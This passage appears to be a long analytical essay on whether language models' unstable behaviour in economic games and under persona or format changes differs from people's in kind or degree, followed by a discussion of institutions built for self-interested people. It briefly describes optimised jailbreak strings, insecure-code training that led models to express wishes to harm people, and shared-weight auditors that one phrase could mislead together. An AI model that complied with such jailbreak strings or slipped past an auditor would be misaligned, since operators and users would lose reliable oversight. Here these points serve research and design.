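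This effect is in the same direction as in people, but the ordinary instructions, unlike the moralised ones, call the game a "repeated Prisoner's Dilemma". A model trained on many textbooks may defect because of that name. Testing a third version, with neutral verbs and no name, would show how much of the effect comes from the moral words.

Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect from a change that has no moral content. They told each model to be strategic and to maximise its own points, and wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of a model played each other, switching from the paragraph to the bulleted list changed cooperation by these amounts:

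| Model | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

The two largest shifts are more than twice the 35 points by which the most famous label changed people's cooperation. People seem unlikely to cooperate 76 points less because their instructions had bullet points.

Over ten rounds between two copies, a small difference could grow, since one early defection may provoke others. That isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's play also differed against a program that cooperates whatever the other player does. Against this program, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so two players' averages can differ by at most 2 points. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, so it must have defected in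 practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph.

This is strong evidence that the two models with the largest shifts are unstable under a morally irrelevant change. DeepSeek-V3.2's result means that such instability isn't a general property of language models. The test varied the persona, so a developer who counts the configured model as the person would have to accept that a bullet point can create a different person.

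### When the community approves

The wording experiments do not show whether models respond to norms at all. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) tested this by varying the norm directly. A user describes a game to the model, states what percentage of the wider community thinks the cooperative action is good, and asks what to do. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B each answered every version 1,000 times.

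In one of the games, Snowdrift, both players receive $3 if at least one of them does a job that costs $1.50. If both do it, they split the cost. If the other player does the job with probability p, cooperating, or doing the job, earns $1.50 + $0.75p on average, and defecting, or leaving it to the other player, earns $3p. Defecting earns more when p is above two thirds.

When the prompt gave only the payoffs and the community's opinion, all three models tended to recommend cooperating less as more of the community approved of it. They recommended it least when approval was between 65 and 90 percent. The models seem to have treated approval as a sign that the other player would cooperate and could be exploited. When the user added that he also cared about acting consistently and about matching the community's beliefs, the models generally recommended cooperating more as approval rose.

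The reversal is large but reasonable, because the user asked for advice and then named another goal, which should change an adviser's answer. The default answer is better evidence of a difference from people, because participants in Krupka and Weber's experiments moved towards what others considered appropriate without anyone telling them to care. But nobody has tested people on this version of Snowdrift, and some of them might also exploit a cooperative community.

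In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated consistently only when the user cared about conformity and did not have to state a belief in public. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that a public statement gives the user an easy way to conform, since the user can praise cooperation and then defect.

### Eight models and ten dollars

*Benevolent Dictators*, the most thorough test of the dictator game, used eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction to divide a sum with another participant, and ran each ten times. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight versions of each. The system prompts included an empty one, three short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" and four long ones from commercial products. The units included dollars, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

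Most models centred on an equal split under nearly every condition, whereas people give 28 percent on average. When models didn't split the money equally, they usually gave more than half. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of it, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept more for itself than the others did.

The short system prompts changed little, except for Mixtral. DeepSeek's long product prompt made several models more generous, as did Grok's, although there is no obvious reason a product prompt should make a model give a stranger more money. Einwiller and colleagues are inconsistent about which models changed. They list Llama and DeepSeek among those that DeepSeek's prompt made more generous, but also say that Llama hardly changed with the system prompt and that DeepSeek was very steady in all settings. Claude 3 Haiku is the only model they consistently describe as steady.

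Gemini 2.0 Flash was the clearest case of instability. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so the same norm applies, and there is no reason to expect people who know the abbreviation to treat them differently. Gemini also gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, found a similar mismatch in the prisoner's dilemma. People in an earlier experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues cooperated less as the stakes rose. ChatGPT-4.0 almost always defected whatever the stakes, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro followed the human pattern only under particular conditions. Higher stakes tempt people more to be selfish, but a model can't spend the money mentioned in its prompt, so there is little reason to expect the human pattern unless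 the model has learned it from text.

The method may exaggerate how erratic some models were, because each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into the amounts kept and given. A model that sometimes confused the two amounts would look unpredictable or extravagantly generous, even if its original answers were sensible. Having a second model or a person check the conversions would rule this out.

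### Choosing and predicting

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, measured preferences with a standard human task. A participant makes six choices, each among nine ways of allocating points to herself and another person. Her social value orientation is the angle

arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for herself − 50)).

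A person who always takes the most points for herself, but is generous when that doesn't reduce her own points, scores about 8 degrees. Someone who always picks the most equal allocation scores about 37 degrees. Both scores were among the most common in the human sample, and all eight models' average scores fell between them.

The researchers listed the nine options in the usual order or in reverse, and asked each model either to choose as a participant or to predict what a participant would choose. Most models' answers changed little between choosing and predicting. With the usual order, however, GPT-5.4 made self-interested choices but predicted that participants would make prosocial ones. These answers can be consistent, since a selfish person can recognize that others are less selfish.

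The order effect is better evidence of instability, because reversing a list gives no reason to prefer a different allocation. Reversal made Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano less prosocial and GPT-5.4 more so. Saponara and colleagues conclude that these scores depend on the task and don't reflect stable preferences like people's. They didn't reverse the list for people, so the size of the human order effect is unknown. The comparison counts against the models only if that effect is fairly small.

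In another game, the same models changed their play less than people did. Two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking 75 percent of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. If nobody ever takes it, the players get nothing in one version and split it equally in the other. A purely selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn should take the pot at once in both versions. People passed more in the equal-split version, but most models played almost the same way in both. GPT-5.1 was an exception and always passed in the equal-split version.

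People respond to the prospect of a fair outcome, so ignoring it is not a sign of good character. Some of the models may simply have misunderstood the game. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B passed a test of the rules less than 23 percent of the time, and the researchers switched off reasoning for all eight models.

### Generosity inside the network

Two answers can differ because of wording and still have a common internal cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the Zhang, Wang and Su who studied personality traits) looked for such a cause in Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). In a dictator game with 100 units, the model gave away 46.4 percent with no persona. With two personas that differed by a single word, it gave away 49.1 percent as a generous decision-maker and 22.1 percent as a selfish one.

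The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They selected the 2,048 features whose activity differed most between the generous and selfish personas. Then they kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the activity recorded under the selfish one. Changing 328 features associated with step-by-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 features chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048.

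Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into one adjustment and applied it to the model in other games, without any persona. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another player, who decides how much to return. The model invested 16.4 percent without the adjustment, 43.2 percent with it, and 2.8 percent with it reversed. Contributions to a common fund rose and fell in the same way, while answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed.

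Something in this model therefore influences generosity in several games, as a global trait would, but it's unclear how much of the model's ordinary behaviour it explains. The researchers found it by contrasting personas and then forced it up or down. They didn't test whether it also causes the shifts that come from bullet points or "BTC". It may mostly be how the model follows an instruction to be generous or selfish.

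### Why an equal split may be only a rule

When a person always gives half, it is reasonable to infer a stable disposition to be fair, because they lose whatever they give. A model usually loses nothing by giving, so its equal splits don't show that it resisted a temptation to keep more. Einwiller and colleagues mention this lack of self-interest as one possible explanation for equal splits, along with biases from training and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer.

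The model may instead have learned a narrow rule, such as "when asked to divide money, divide it equally". Llama 3.1 8B fits this description fairly well. Telling it to be generous raised its giving by less than 3 points and left the average just short of half. Its low investment in the trust game is also odd for a player that prefers equal outcomes. In the usual version, the experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the other player starts with nothing. An investor who sends $25 out of $100 leaves both players with $75 before any repayment. Sending $16.40 leaves the investor with $83.60 and the other player with $49.20, and any repayment widens the gap.

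Other models show a similar contrast between games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. They didn't test the eight models from *Benevolent Dictators* as a group, so this doesn't prove that the same model both splits money equally and defects. But a tester shouldn't infer from equal splits that a model will cooperate, even though people's generosity in the dictator game carries over to other games to some extent.

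Teo instead proposes that models reproduce the game-theoretic solutions in their training text. That could explain the defections, but it doesn't explain the results of the dictator game. The textbook solution for a selfish player in that game is to give nothing, yet Teo's own table shows models giving more than people. If models are reproducing something there, it is more likely the social norm, which Niszczota and Antoniou take to be an equal split.

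Their formula for norm-following helps to separate a rule from a disposition. Under a norm of $5, a player who cares enough about the norm (γ = 5) gives $4.90, which a tester could easily mistake for a fixed rule. If the norm falls to $3, she gives $2.90, while a player with the fixed rule still gives $5. *Benevolent Dictators* didn't tell the models who had earned the money or who needed it, so its equal splits fit both descriptions. A tester has to change the facts that bear on fairness:

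| Change to a game with $100 | A rule to give half | A player who responds to what is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient gets $4 for each dollar given | $50 | $20, if fairness means equal earnings |
| The recipient gets 25 cents for each dollar given | $50 | $80, if fairness means equal earnings |
| The dictator earned the money | $50 | Probably less than $50 |
| The recipient is much poorer | $50 | Probably more than $50 |

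Zhang and colleagues already used the multipliers in the first two rows to test their adjustment, so those versions need no new design. A player could reasonably reject equal earnings when giving is very inefficient, so the second row is weaker evidence than the first. It matters whether the gift changes for a reason and stays the same when only the currency's name changes.

People would pass at least part of this test. When dictators had earned the money, more than 70 percent gave nothing, so fewer than 30 percent could have been following a rule to split every sum equally.

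## How to decide whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

A model whose behaviour shifts twice as far as people's is less stable than they are, but the difference may be only one of degree. It would be a difference in kind if something else produced the shift. Suppose a customer rings a helpline on Monday and gets a patient answer, then rings on Tuesday and gets a curt one. The same clerk may have been tired on Tuesday, or a different clerk may have answered. The change in tone could be equally large in both cases, but a night's sleep would help only if the same clerk took both calls, and only then could the clerk remember Monday's call.

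Two tests apply to each claimed difference between models and people. The first is whether any person also shows the trait said to set models apart. If so, the difference is at most one of degree. The second is whether the difference would remain if models had lasting memory and operators never changed their prompts. If it would disappear, it comes from how companies deploy models today rather than from language models as such, though it still matters to anyone dealing with those models.

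### The case for degree

People take on roles too. A debt collector may press strangers for money all day and lend freely to her friends in the evening. If she moves to a charity that advises debtors, she will soon argue for debtors on her new employer's instructions. Most studies that record behaviour from moment to moment find more variation within persons than between them, so variation alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

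Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) tested whether thinking about their jobs can change how honest people are. According to a summary from the University of Zurich, they asked some employees of a large international bank about their work, such as which bank employed them, and others about their leisure. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. A winning toss was worth about $20. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports should average about 50 percent wins.

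The 67 employees who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, and the 61 who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2 percent, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. If nobody reported a win as a loss, those reminded of work called about 16 percent of their losing tosses wins (8.2 / 50), and the other group did so for about 3 percent. A similar reminder had no such effect on 133 employees in other industries. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* mentions a related study in which prison inmates cheated more when reminded of their criminal past.

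*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The reminder had no significant effect in either region. In the Asia-Pacific sample, it raised the average by about 0.1 wins in ten tosses, compared with 0.66 in the original study.

Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their staff take part (Ritter, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, 2019). The bank they had studied had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. Their objection is reasonable, since only two of the 27 institutions the replication team approached agreed to take part, both of them commercial banks (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*,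 2019). The replication team also considers this a possible explanation for the different results.

The reminder may have failed in the Middle East. The researchers checked whether it had made people think of banking by asking them to complete words such as "\_ \_ o c k". Of the 71 bankers reminded of work, two wrote "stock" and 47 wrote "clock". A similar check suggested that the reminder had worked in the Asia-Pacific sample, so a failed reminder can't explain the main result.

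The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggested. If reports varied slightly more than honestly reported coin tosses would, the margin of error is about 6 points either way for the original difference of 6.6 points, and about 3 for the Asia-Pacific difference of about 1 point. A true effect of two or three points would be consistent with both results.

The bankers therefore offer only weak support for the view that the difference is one of degree. Reminding people of their profession may make them slightly less honest in some workplaces, but nobody tested the same banker in both roles. The original participants had also worked in banking for more than 11 years on average, so the questions reminded them of an identity they already had, whereas a system prompt can give a model a new one. Studies of direct instructions are better evidence that people change with their role, since Milgram's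 participants gave far more severe shocks when the experimenter was in the room than when he gave his instructions by telephone.

The case for degree also rests on the dispositions that training leaves in a model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide the model's task. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It also tended to favour the more pleasant task across 50 versions that used other tasks and swapped heads and tails. Before post-training, the same network typically gave both outcomes about equal chances.

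The model showed this preference while completing the user's words, not replying as the Assistant, so the preference isn't confined to the Assistant role. We would expect roughly this if the model had a disposition underneath that role.

Defaults also seem to differ between models. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) describes the AI village, an experiment in which models from several companies work on weekly challenges in a shared setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its software was broken, quit a chess tournament and wrote in its log that its competitors were "smug bastards", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed polite. Gemini 3 Pro was suspicious in much the same way as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it tended to look for workarounds where the older model gave up.

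These are a journalist's observations, not a controlled comparison. The models also keep logs, and Gemini's suspicions may have lasted partly because it reread its logs, though a person can also prolong a grievance by rereading a diary.

### The case for kind

The idea that a chatbot is playing a part owes much to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, who built on work by Janus (2022). They explain that developers can make a network that predicts text hold a conversation by putting a hidden prompt before the user's first message. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The network then continues the text in the most plausible way, by writing what an assistant of that description would say. But the user's messages become part of the same text, so a long conversation can extend or overwrite the original description.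 Shanahan and colleagues think this helps explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023 and told others that it loved them.

They compare the network to an improviser rather than a scripted actor, who has studied one character in advance. Their example is twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. The network can answer every question without having picked anything, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the network will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

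On this account, the network hasn't settled on one character at the start either. The text so far leaves open a range of characters, and each new sentence narrows that range. There is no real self behind them, and the paper concludes that "it is role-play all the way down". If this is right, asking whether the network's own character is stable is like asking whether the object in the game was heavy before the network had named one.

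The paper is about networks that have only been through pre-training, so it doesn't show that they remain equally uncommitted after post-training. It also gives an easy fix for the game, which is to let the network write down an object in a hidden note. Part of the lack of commitment therefore comes from not having such a note.

Even so, the role-play account suggests several ways in which models might differ from people in kind.

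**The operator can rewrite the model's self-description.** An operator can write "You are a ruthless trader" in the text from which the network infers who is speaking. An employer can tell a clerk what to do but can't replace her name, past or conscience this way. Rewriting the description is easy and takes effect with the next reply, and the customer usually can't see it. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns in networks' internal activity for traits such as sycophancy. At least for these traits, system prompts and further training strengthen or weaken the same patterns.

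Without stored memory, a model carries nothing from one conversation into the next. A person who cheats a customer in the morning, by contrast, remembers it in the afternoon and may feel ashamed or worry about being caught.

**Copies shift together.** Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of treating customers unfairly on a given day. On most days, between 36 and 64 clerks will do so. Now suppose the bank instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, and a phrase that appears in the instructions on 5 percent of days makes every copy treat customers unfairly. Each copy is unfair as often as each clerk, but all 1,000 copies are unfair on the same days. No measure of how much an individual varies would reveal this difference.

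**Nobody has shown that models have lasting if-then patterns of their own.** A model's variation might lack the order that a person's often has.

The evidence for this last claim is thin. *Personas Are Not People* gives a proof, under two assumptions, that simulations built on fixed personas can't reproduce how a person's responses differ from those typical of their group. The proof concerns whether a simulation can match particular real people, so it doesn't rule out a model having a pattern of its own, like the interaction in the invented table of three system prompts.

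A tester could look for such patterns in several models with the method Shoda and his co-authors used on children at camp, then reword the situations and check whether each model's profile recurs. Rewording is essential because a model with fixed weights will give much the same answers to identical text whether or not it has anything like a character.

### What post-training may add

Marks and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of role-play to post-trained models. In their view, the Assistant is still a character after post-training, and it makes sense to discuss its psychology, just as we can discuss Hamlet's.

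They leave open what lies behind the character, and the possibilities they describe have different consequences for the comparison with people:

- The network may be a neutral simulator with no goals of its own. The Assistant is then the only candidate for a person, and a prompt that replaces the Assistant replaces the person.
- Another humanlike character may be playing the Assistant. A model would then be built rather like an actor in costume, which favours degree.
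- The network may have alien goals and use the Assistant as a mask. This would be a difference in kind even if the Assistant's behaviour were steadier than any person's.
- A simple mechanism may choose which of several characters replies.

That last possibility shows why behavior alone may not settle the question. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, and the user would read the same denial either way.

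The evidence doesn't favour either extreme, a hidden agent with firm goals of its own or a pure predictor of text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. A hidden agent would presumably have shown more of its goals there. But a pure predictor shouldn't favour one result of a coin toss over another. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, and they think such observations do little to decide between the possibilities.

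Their account also predicts that models' traits will spread widely. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a wish to harm people. The models didn't do this when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The proposed explanation is that the network infers what sort of person would write the code it is being trained to write. Someone who adds flaws to code unasked may well be malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions. Pillay points out that people's technical skills aren't inherently linked to their personality.

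If this explanation is right, models may have something closer to global traits than most people do. Harman and Doris argued that people wrongly expect one act to reveal a whole character. A network that learned about character from what people write could have picked up that expectation and come to behave in line with it. That would be a structural difference from people, but the opposite of the one suggested by the usual complaint that models have no character.

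The account may also make models look more like people than they are. Shanahan told Pillay that he agrees with its basic framework but worries that it centres too much on humans, since models can also play mythical and non-human roles.

### Actors, soldiers and lawyers

The most striking feature of models is that someone else can give them a new identity, and actors share this feature. An actor can play a saint in the afternoon and a murderer in the evening. But he also has a life offstage, where his friends can find out what he is like, and he will stop acting if the theatre catches fire. The coin-toss experiment is some evidence that models have something like a life offstage, but it is only one experiment on one company's models.

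The comparison with actors fails when role-play has real consequences. A model that plays a thief while it has access to a company's bank account really moves the money, whereas an actor playing a thief on stage steals nothing. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look moot once the role-play affects the world. So people's ability to play ruthless characters is a poor reason to feel reassured about models that can be told to be ruthless.

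Lawyers are a better comparison for models that do real work. What a lawyer says depends largely on her clients' interests, so she may argue for a tenant on Monday and a landlord on Tuesday. Nobody calls her inconsistent, because her duty not to mislead the court stays the same. A model would resemble her if some of its dispositions stayed the same no matter what its operator wrote. At least one disposition seems fairly robust. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it changed the subject every time, although nothing in the text suggested a conversation with an assistant. Fairness may be much less robust. In the dictator game, replacing "generous" with "selfish" in the persona more than halved what Llama 3.1 8B gave away.

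The court also knows which side a lawyer is on, while a user usually can't read the system prompt. This secrecy is a good reason for disclosure rules, but it isn't a difference in kind, because people follow hidden instructions too. For example, a shop assistant may push the most expensive phone without telling customers that his manager told him to.

Soldiers are the human case closest to copies that shift together, since one order can change what a whole regiment does. Soldiers and copies differ in how closely they move together, which a correlation can measure. For the 1,000 clerks, the number who are unfair on a given day has a standard deviation of about 7 if they act independently. It rises to about 49 if their behaviour correlates at only 0.05, perhaps because they share a manager, and to about 218 if they all always act alike. People under common orders are somewhere on this scale.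 Copies of one model with one prompt are near the top but not quite at it, because they receive different messages from customers and their replies involve some randomness.

A statistician could therefore call this a difference of degree, but being near the top of the scale removes a safeguard. In Milgram's experiment five, 14 of the 40 participants eventually refused to continue, so an employer who gave 40 people the same bad order could expect some of them to object. If 40 copies of a model receive that order, either all of them or none of them may object.

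Zou and colleagues (2023) used optimisation to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Even a failure this strange has a loose human counterpart. No argument or temptation works on people this way, but alcohol does change their conduct without giving them a reason. Marks and colleagues similarly liken the effect to getting a story's author drunk.

### With lasting memory and a fixed prompt

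The lack of carry-over between conversations is the weakest argument for a difference of kind, because giving models memory would largely remove it. Memory also isn't what gives a person a character. Someone with severe amnesia may forget yesterday's conversation, but her character usually stays the same. A model with no memory could likewise behave the same way in every conversation, because its weights don't change.

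Memory might also give models the if-then patterns that nobody has yet shown in them. A model that had recorded several bad deals with traders might become wary of traders but still trust everyone else. *Personas Are Not People* argues that a growing record of past events isn't enough to reproduce how particular people respond to context, but its tests included no system with such a memory.

A fixed prompt would stop the operator from changing the model's identity, but users could still shift it. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. Emotional conversations could push a model away from the Assistant end of this direction, and it then behaved less like the Assistant. People also act out of character in emotional conversations, so this drift is evidence of a difference in kind only if it goes much further in models or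 follows a different pattern.

Two differences would remain after both changes, at least in part. Copies with separate memories would gradually come to differ, as colleagues do, but a flaw in the weights would still affect them all. Whoever controlled the files could also still edit the prompt and the memories. People can't directly edit one another's memories, and the nearest thing they can do is indoctrination, which takes a long time and often fails.

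The power to edit is the better candidate for a difference in kind, because no human case is close to it, whereas people under orders already shift together to some extent. This doesn't imply that models are erratic. A model whose prompt nobody changes may be steadier than the clerk, though its stability would then depend partly on other people leaving the prompt alone.

### Findings that would decide it

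| Criterion | Finding that would favour kind | Finding that would favour degree | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lasts when the role changes | Once the prompt is known, knowing which model received it adds nothing to a prediction | The same models are the more generous ones in most roles | Marks and colleagues found preferences outside the Assistant's part; evidence across many roles is thin |
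| How much an operator can rewrite | The right prompt can reverse any disposition | Some dispositions hold under every prompt | Some refusals seem robust; generosity can change with one word |
| Effect of memory | A record of past conduct makes a model no more consistent | A record makes it more consistent, as commitments and reputation do for people | Open; the models in Pillay's account kept logs, but there was no comparison without them |
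| How copies fail | Failures cluster far more than among people under the same orders, even when copies have separate memories | Copies with separate memories come to differ as colleagues do | Shared weights make clustering likely; there is no matching human figure |
| If-then patterns | A model's profile disappears when a tester rewords the situations | The profile recurs and differs from other models' profiles | Not shown; *Personas Are Not People* tested whether simulations match real people |
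| What triggers a change | Models react mostly to details that leave people unmoved | Much the same details affect both | Mixed; moral words affect both, while a bulleted list changed two models by more than 75 points and another by about 1 |
| Who can edit the self-description | Operators can replace it at will, and no safeguard prevents this | Developers or rules fix it, so that changing it is slow and visible | Operators can usually change it at once, within limits set by training |

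## How to find out what a human institution assumes about character

Courts, banks and parliaments had to deal with inconsistent people long before psychologists measured the inconsistency. Some of their rules depend on people having a steady character, while others come from writers who thought it reckless to depend on this. The same language model could therefore be a poor substitute for a person in one institution and an adequate one in another.

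Four questions help show what an institution depends on. You can answer each one by imagining that everyone in the institution lacked a single property but was otherwise ordinary, and asking whether the institution would still work.

| Question | Replace everybody with people who | An institution that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need good character? | Do the right thing only when it pays | An unattended farm stall with a cash box |
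| Does it need a predictable response to incentives? | Don't care about money, prison or praise | Parking fines |
| Does it need a record that predicts conduct? | Act tomorrow in ways unrelated to how they acted before | Credit scoring |
| Does it need a lasting person who can be held to account? | Vanish after each act and leave nothing behind | Contracts enforced by damages |

Many institutions depend on more than one of these. A lender needs borrowers who would rather repay than face a lawsuit, whose past payments are some guide to future ones, and who will still exist when the loan falls due, but it doesn't need them to be morally good.

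### Rules written for knaves

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who acts only for private interest. He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He explained that honour restrains people less when they act in a group, because a man's own party will approve of whatever helps it. And because a senate decides by majority vote, the whole senate acts as if no member cared about the public even if self-interest moves only the majority.

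The second effect can be strong. If each of 101 senators has an independent 60 percent chance of putting private interest first, a majority will do so about 98 percent of the time. But if each senator's chance is 40 percent, voting has the opposite effect, and a selfish majority forms only about 2 percent of the time.

Copies of one model don't get this benefit. If 101 copies with the same prompt read the same cases and all fail together in 40 percent of them, their vote also fails in 40 percent. Hume noticed a similar difference between assemblies and kings, and a thousand copies of a model are more like the king. The average ability and virtue of a large assembly's members change little from year to year, so checks on it work regularly. But the crown's power lies with one person, so the same power may be too great in one king's hands and too little in another's.

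Hume also relied on good character more than his maxim suggests. He thought the House of Commons could seize every other power in the British constitution, and that it held back because the crown could offer its members jobs. But by his own account, the crown controlled the votes only with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so his explanation depends partly on some members not being knaves.

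In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison defended the separation of powers in the proposed American constitution on similar grounds. He argued that each branch should have the means to resist the others, and that its officials should have personal motives to do so, so that their ambitions would check one another. He described this as making up for "the defect of better motives". He still considered elections the main control on government and the rival branches an extra precaution.

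An operator who uses one model to check another could easily overlook the conditions in Madison's scheme. He wanted each branch to have a will of its own, with as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others and no control over their pay. If the same company writes the prompts for a model that approves loans and a model that audits the approvals, that company has appointed both. If both also run on the same weights, a phrase that misleads the first may mislead the second. A human auditor, or a model that another organisation selects and instructs, comes closer to what Madison wanted.

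The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes applied the same approach to individuals in 1897. *The Path of the Law* advises anyone who wants to know what the law is to look at it as a "bad man" would. This man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to stay out of prison and keep his money, so he asks what the courts will do to him. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that something unpleasant will follow if he acts a certain way, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount.

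Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He thought practicing law tends to make people good, and he used the bad man only to separate legal questions from moral ones. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate even the conclusions he meant to establish. The example of the bad man shows that much of the law could still work on someone with no virtue, provided he can foresee a penalty and wants to avoid it, but it isn't evidence of what people are like.

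None of these three writers relied mainly on virtue, so a model's lack of stable virtue is not a reason to avoid using it under their rules. But they did rely on private interest, and a model usually has no such interest at stake. An operator can write that the model will lose 100 points for an unfair decision, and some models respond closely to such payoffs, as GPT-4 mostly did in Lorè and Heydari's games. However, nobody takes anything from the model, and the operator can delete the sentence at any time.

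Rules for knaves can govern a configured model indirectly, because a court can fine the company that deploys it when the model is unfair. This works only as far as the company can find out what the model will do and correct it, which is harder if a harmless change of format can alter the model's behaviour.

### When designing for the worst case backfires

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) describe two usual reasons for strict constitutions. One is that people behave as knaves unless something constrains them. The other is that if harm grows faster than the departure from good conduct, designers should plan for the worst case rather than the average one, even if most people aren't bad.

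The second reason is stronger for models than for people because copies fail together. In the earlier example of a bank with either 1,000 clerks or 1,000 copies of a model, an average of 50 are unfair each day in both cases, but the copies are all unfair on the same 5 percent of days. If harm grows with the square of the number that are unfair at once, perhaps because complaints overwhelm the staff who could fix the problems, the expected harm from the copies is about 20 times that from the clerks (50,000 compared with 2,548).

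The usual objection to strict rules is that they can destroy the goodwill they were supposed to replace. In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) studied Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine for the next twelve weeks. Lateness roughly doubled, and it didn't fall when they removed the fine.

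The parents had begun to act like Holmes's bad man, who treats a fine as just a price. In his draft of a book on incentives, Bowles titled the chapter about constitutions for knaves "Machiavelli's Mistake". Writers in the tradition of Hume knew that people have moral motives, but they assumed that incentives don't change those motives, so the effects of the two add together.

An invented example shows what changes if a fine weakens courtesy. Of 100 parents, 80 arrive on time out of courtesy, and a fine would get half of anyone who lacks that motive to arrive on time. If courtesy is unaffected, the fine raises the number of punctual parents from 80 to 90. But if the fine makes 30 of the courteous parents feel that they are now paying for the teacher's time, only 50 still come on time out of courtesy. Half of the other 50 come on time because of the fine, so the total is 75, fewer than with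 no fine. A fine large enough to work on nine in ten parents who lack courtesy would still bring at least 90 in on time, even if it destroyed everybody's courtesy.

The day-care study is weaker evidence that fines erode virtue than people often suppose. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a penalty may change what people know. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would expel her child. She learned from the fine that the consequence was only a small payment, and she still knew this after the centre removed it. Even a purely selfish parent could react this way. One field study in a small group of centres can't show whether the parents lost virtue or learned something new, though both explanations imply that a small fine can be worse than none.

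A survey co-written by Frey found convincing evidence, from laboratory and field studies, that incentives sometimes weaken people's own motives and sometimes strengthen them. In some cases this effect outweighed the effect of the price. Bohnet, Frey and a co-author found in a laboratory experiment that people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. Moderate enforcement crowded out trustworthiness and was presumably still too uncertain to deter cheating.

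In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, Frey (1997) applied this reasoning to government, arguing that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation but should also convey trust in citizens and politicians. *In defense of knavish constitutions* replies that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with firm constraints cultivate virtue better than those without.

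The evidence about fines does little to settle that dispute. A fine puts a price on an act. Under Madison's separation of powers, Congress can block a president without attaching a price to what he does, and it isn't obvious why this should make him less public-spirited. Frey's case is therefore stronger against small penalties for ordinary citizens than against checks on people in power.

It is not known whether rules of this kind crowd out anything in a model, but a tester could find out with little effort by having a configured model make the same decision with no stated penalty, a small one and a large one. Unlike the parents, who could not forget the fine, a model with no stored memory should return to its earlier behaviour once the penalty is removed and a new conversation starts, because it then reads exactly the same text as it did before the penalty was added.

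### Commons that depend on neighbours

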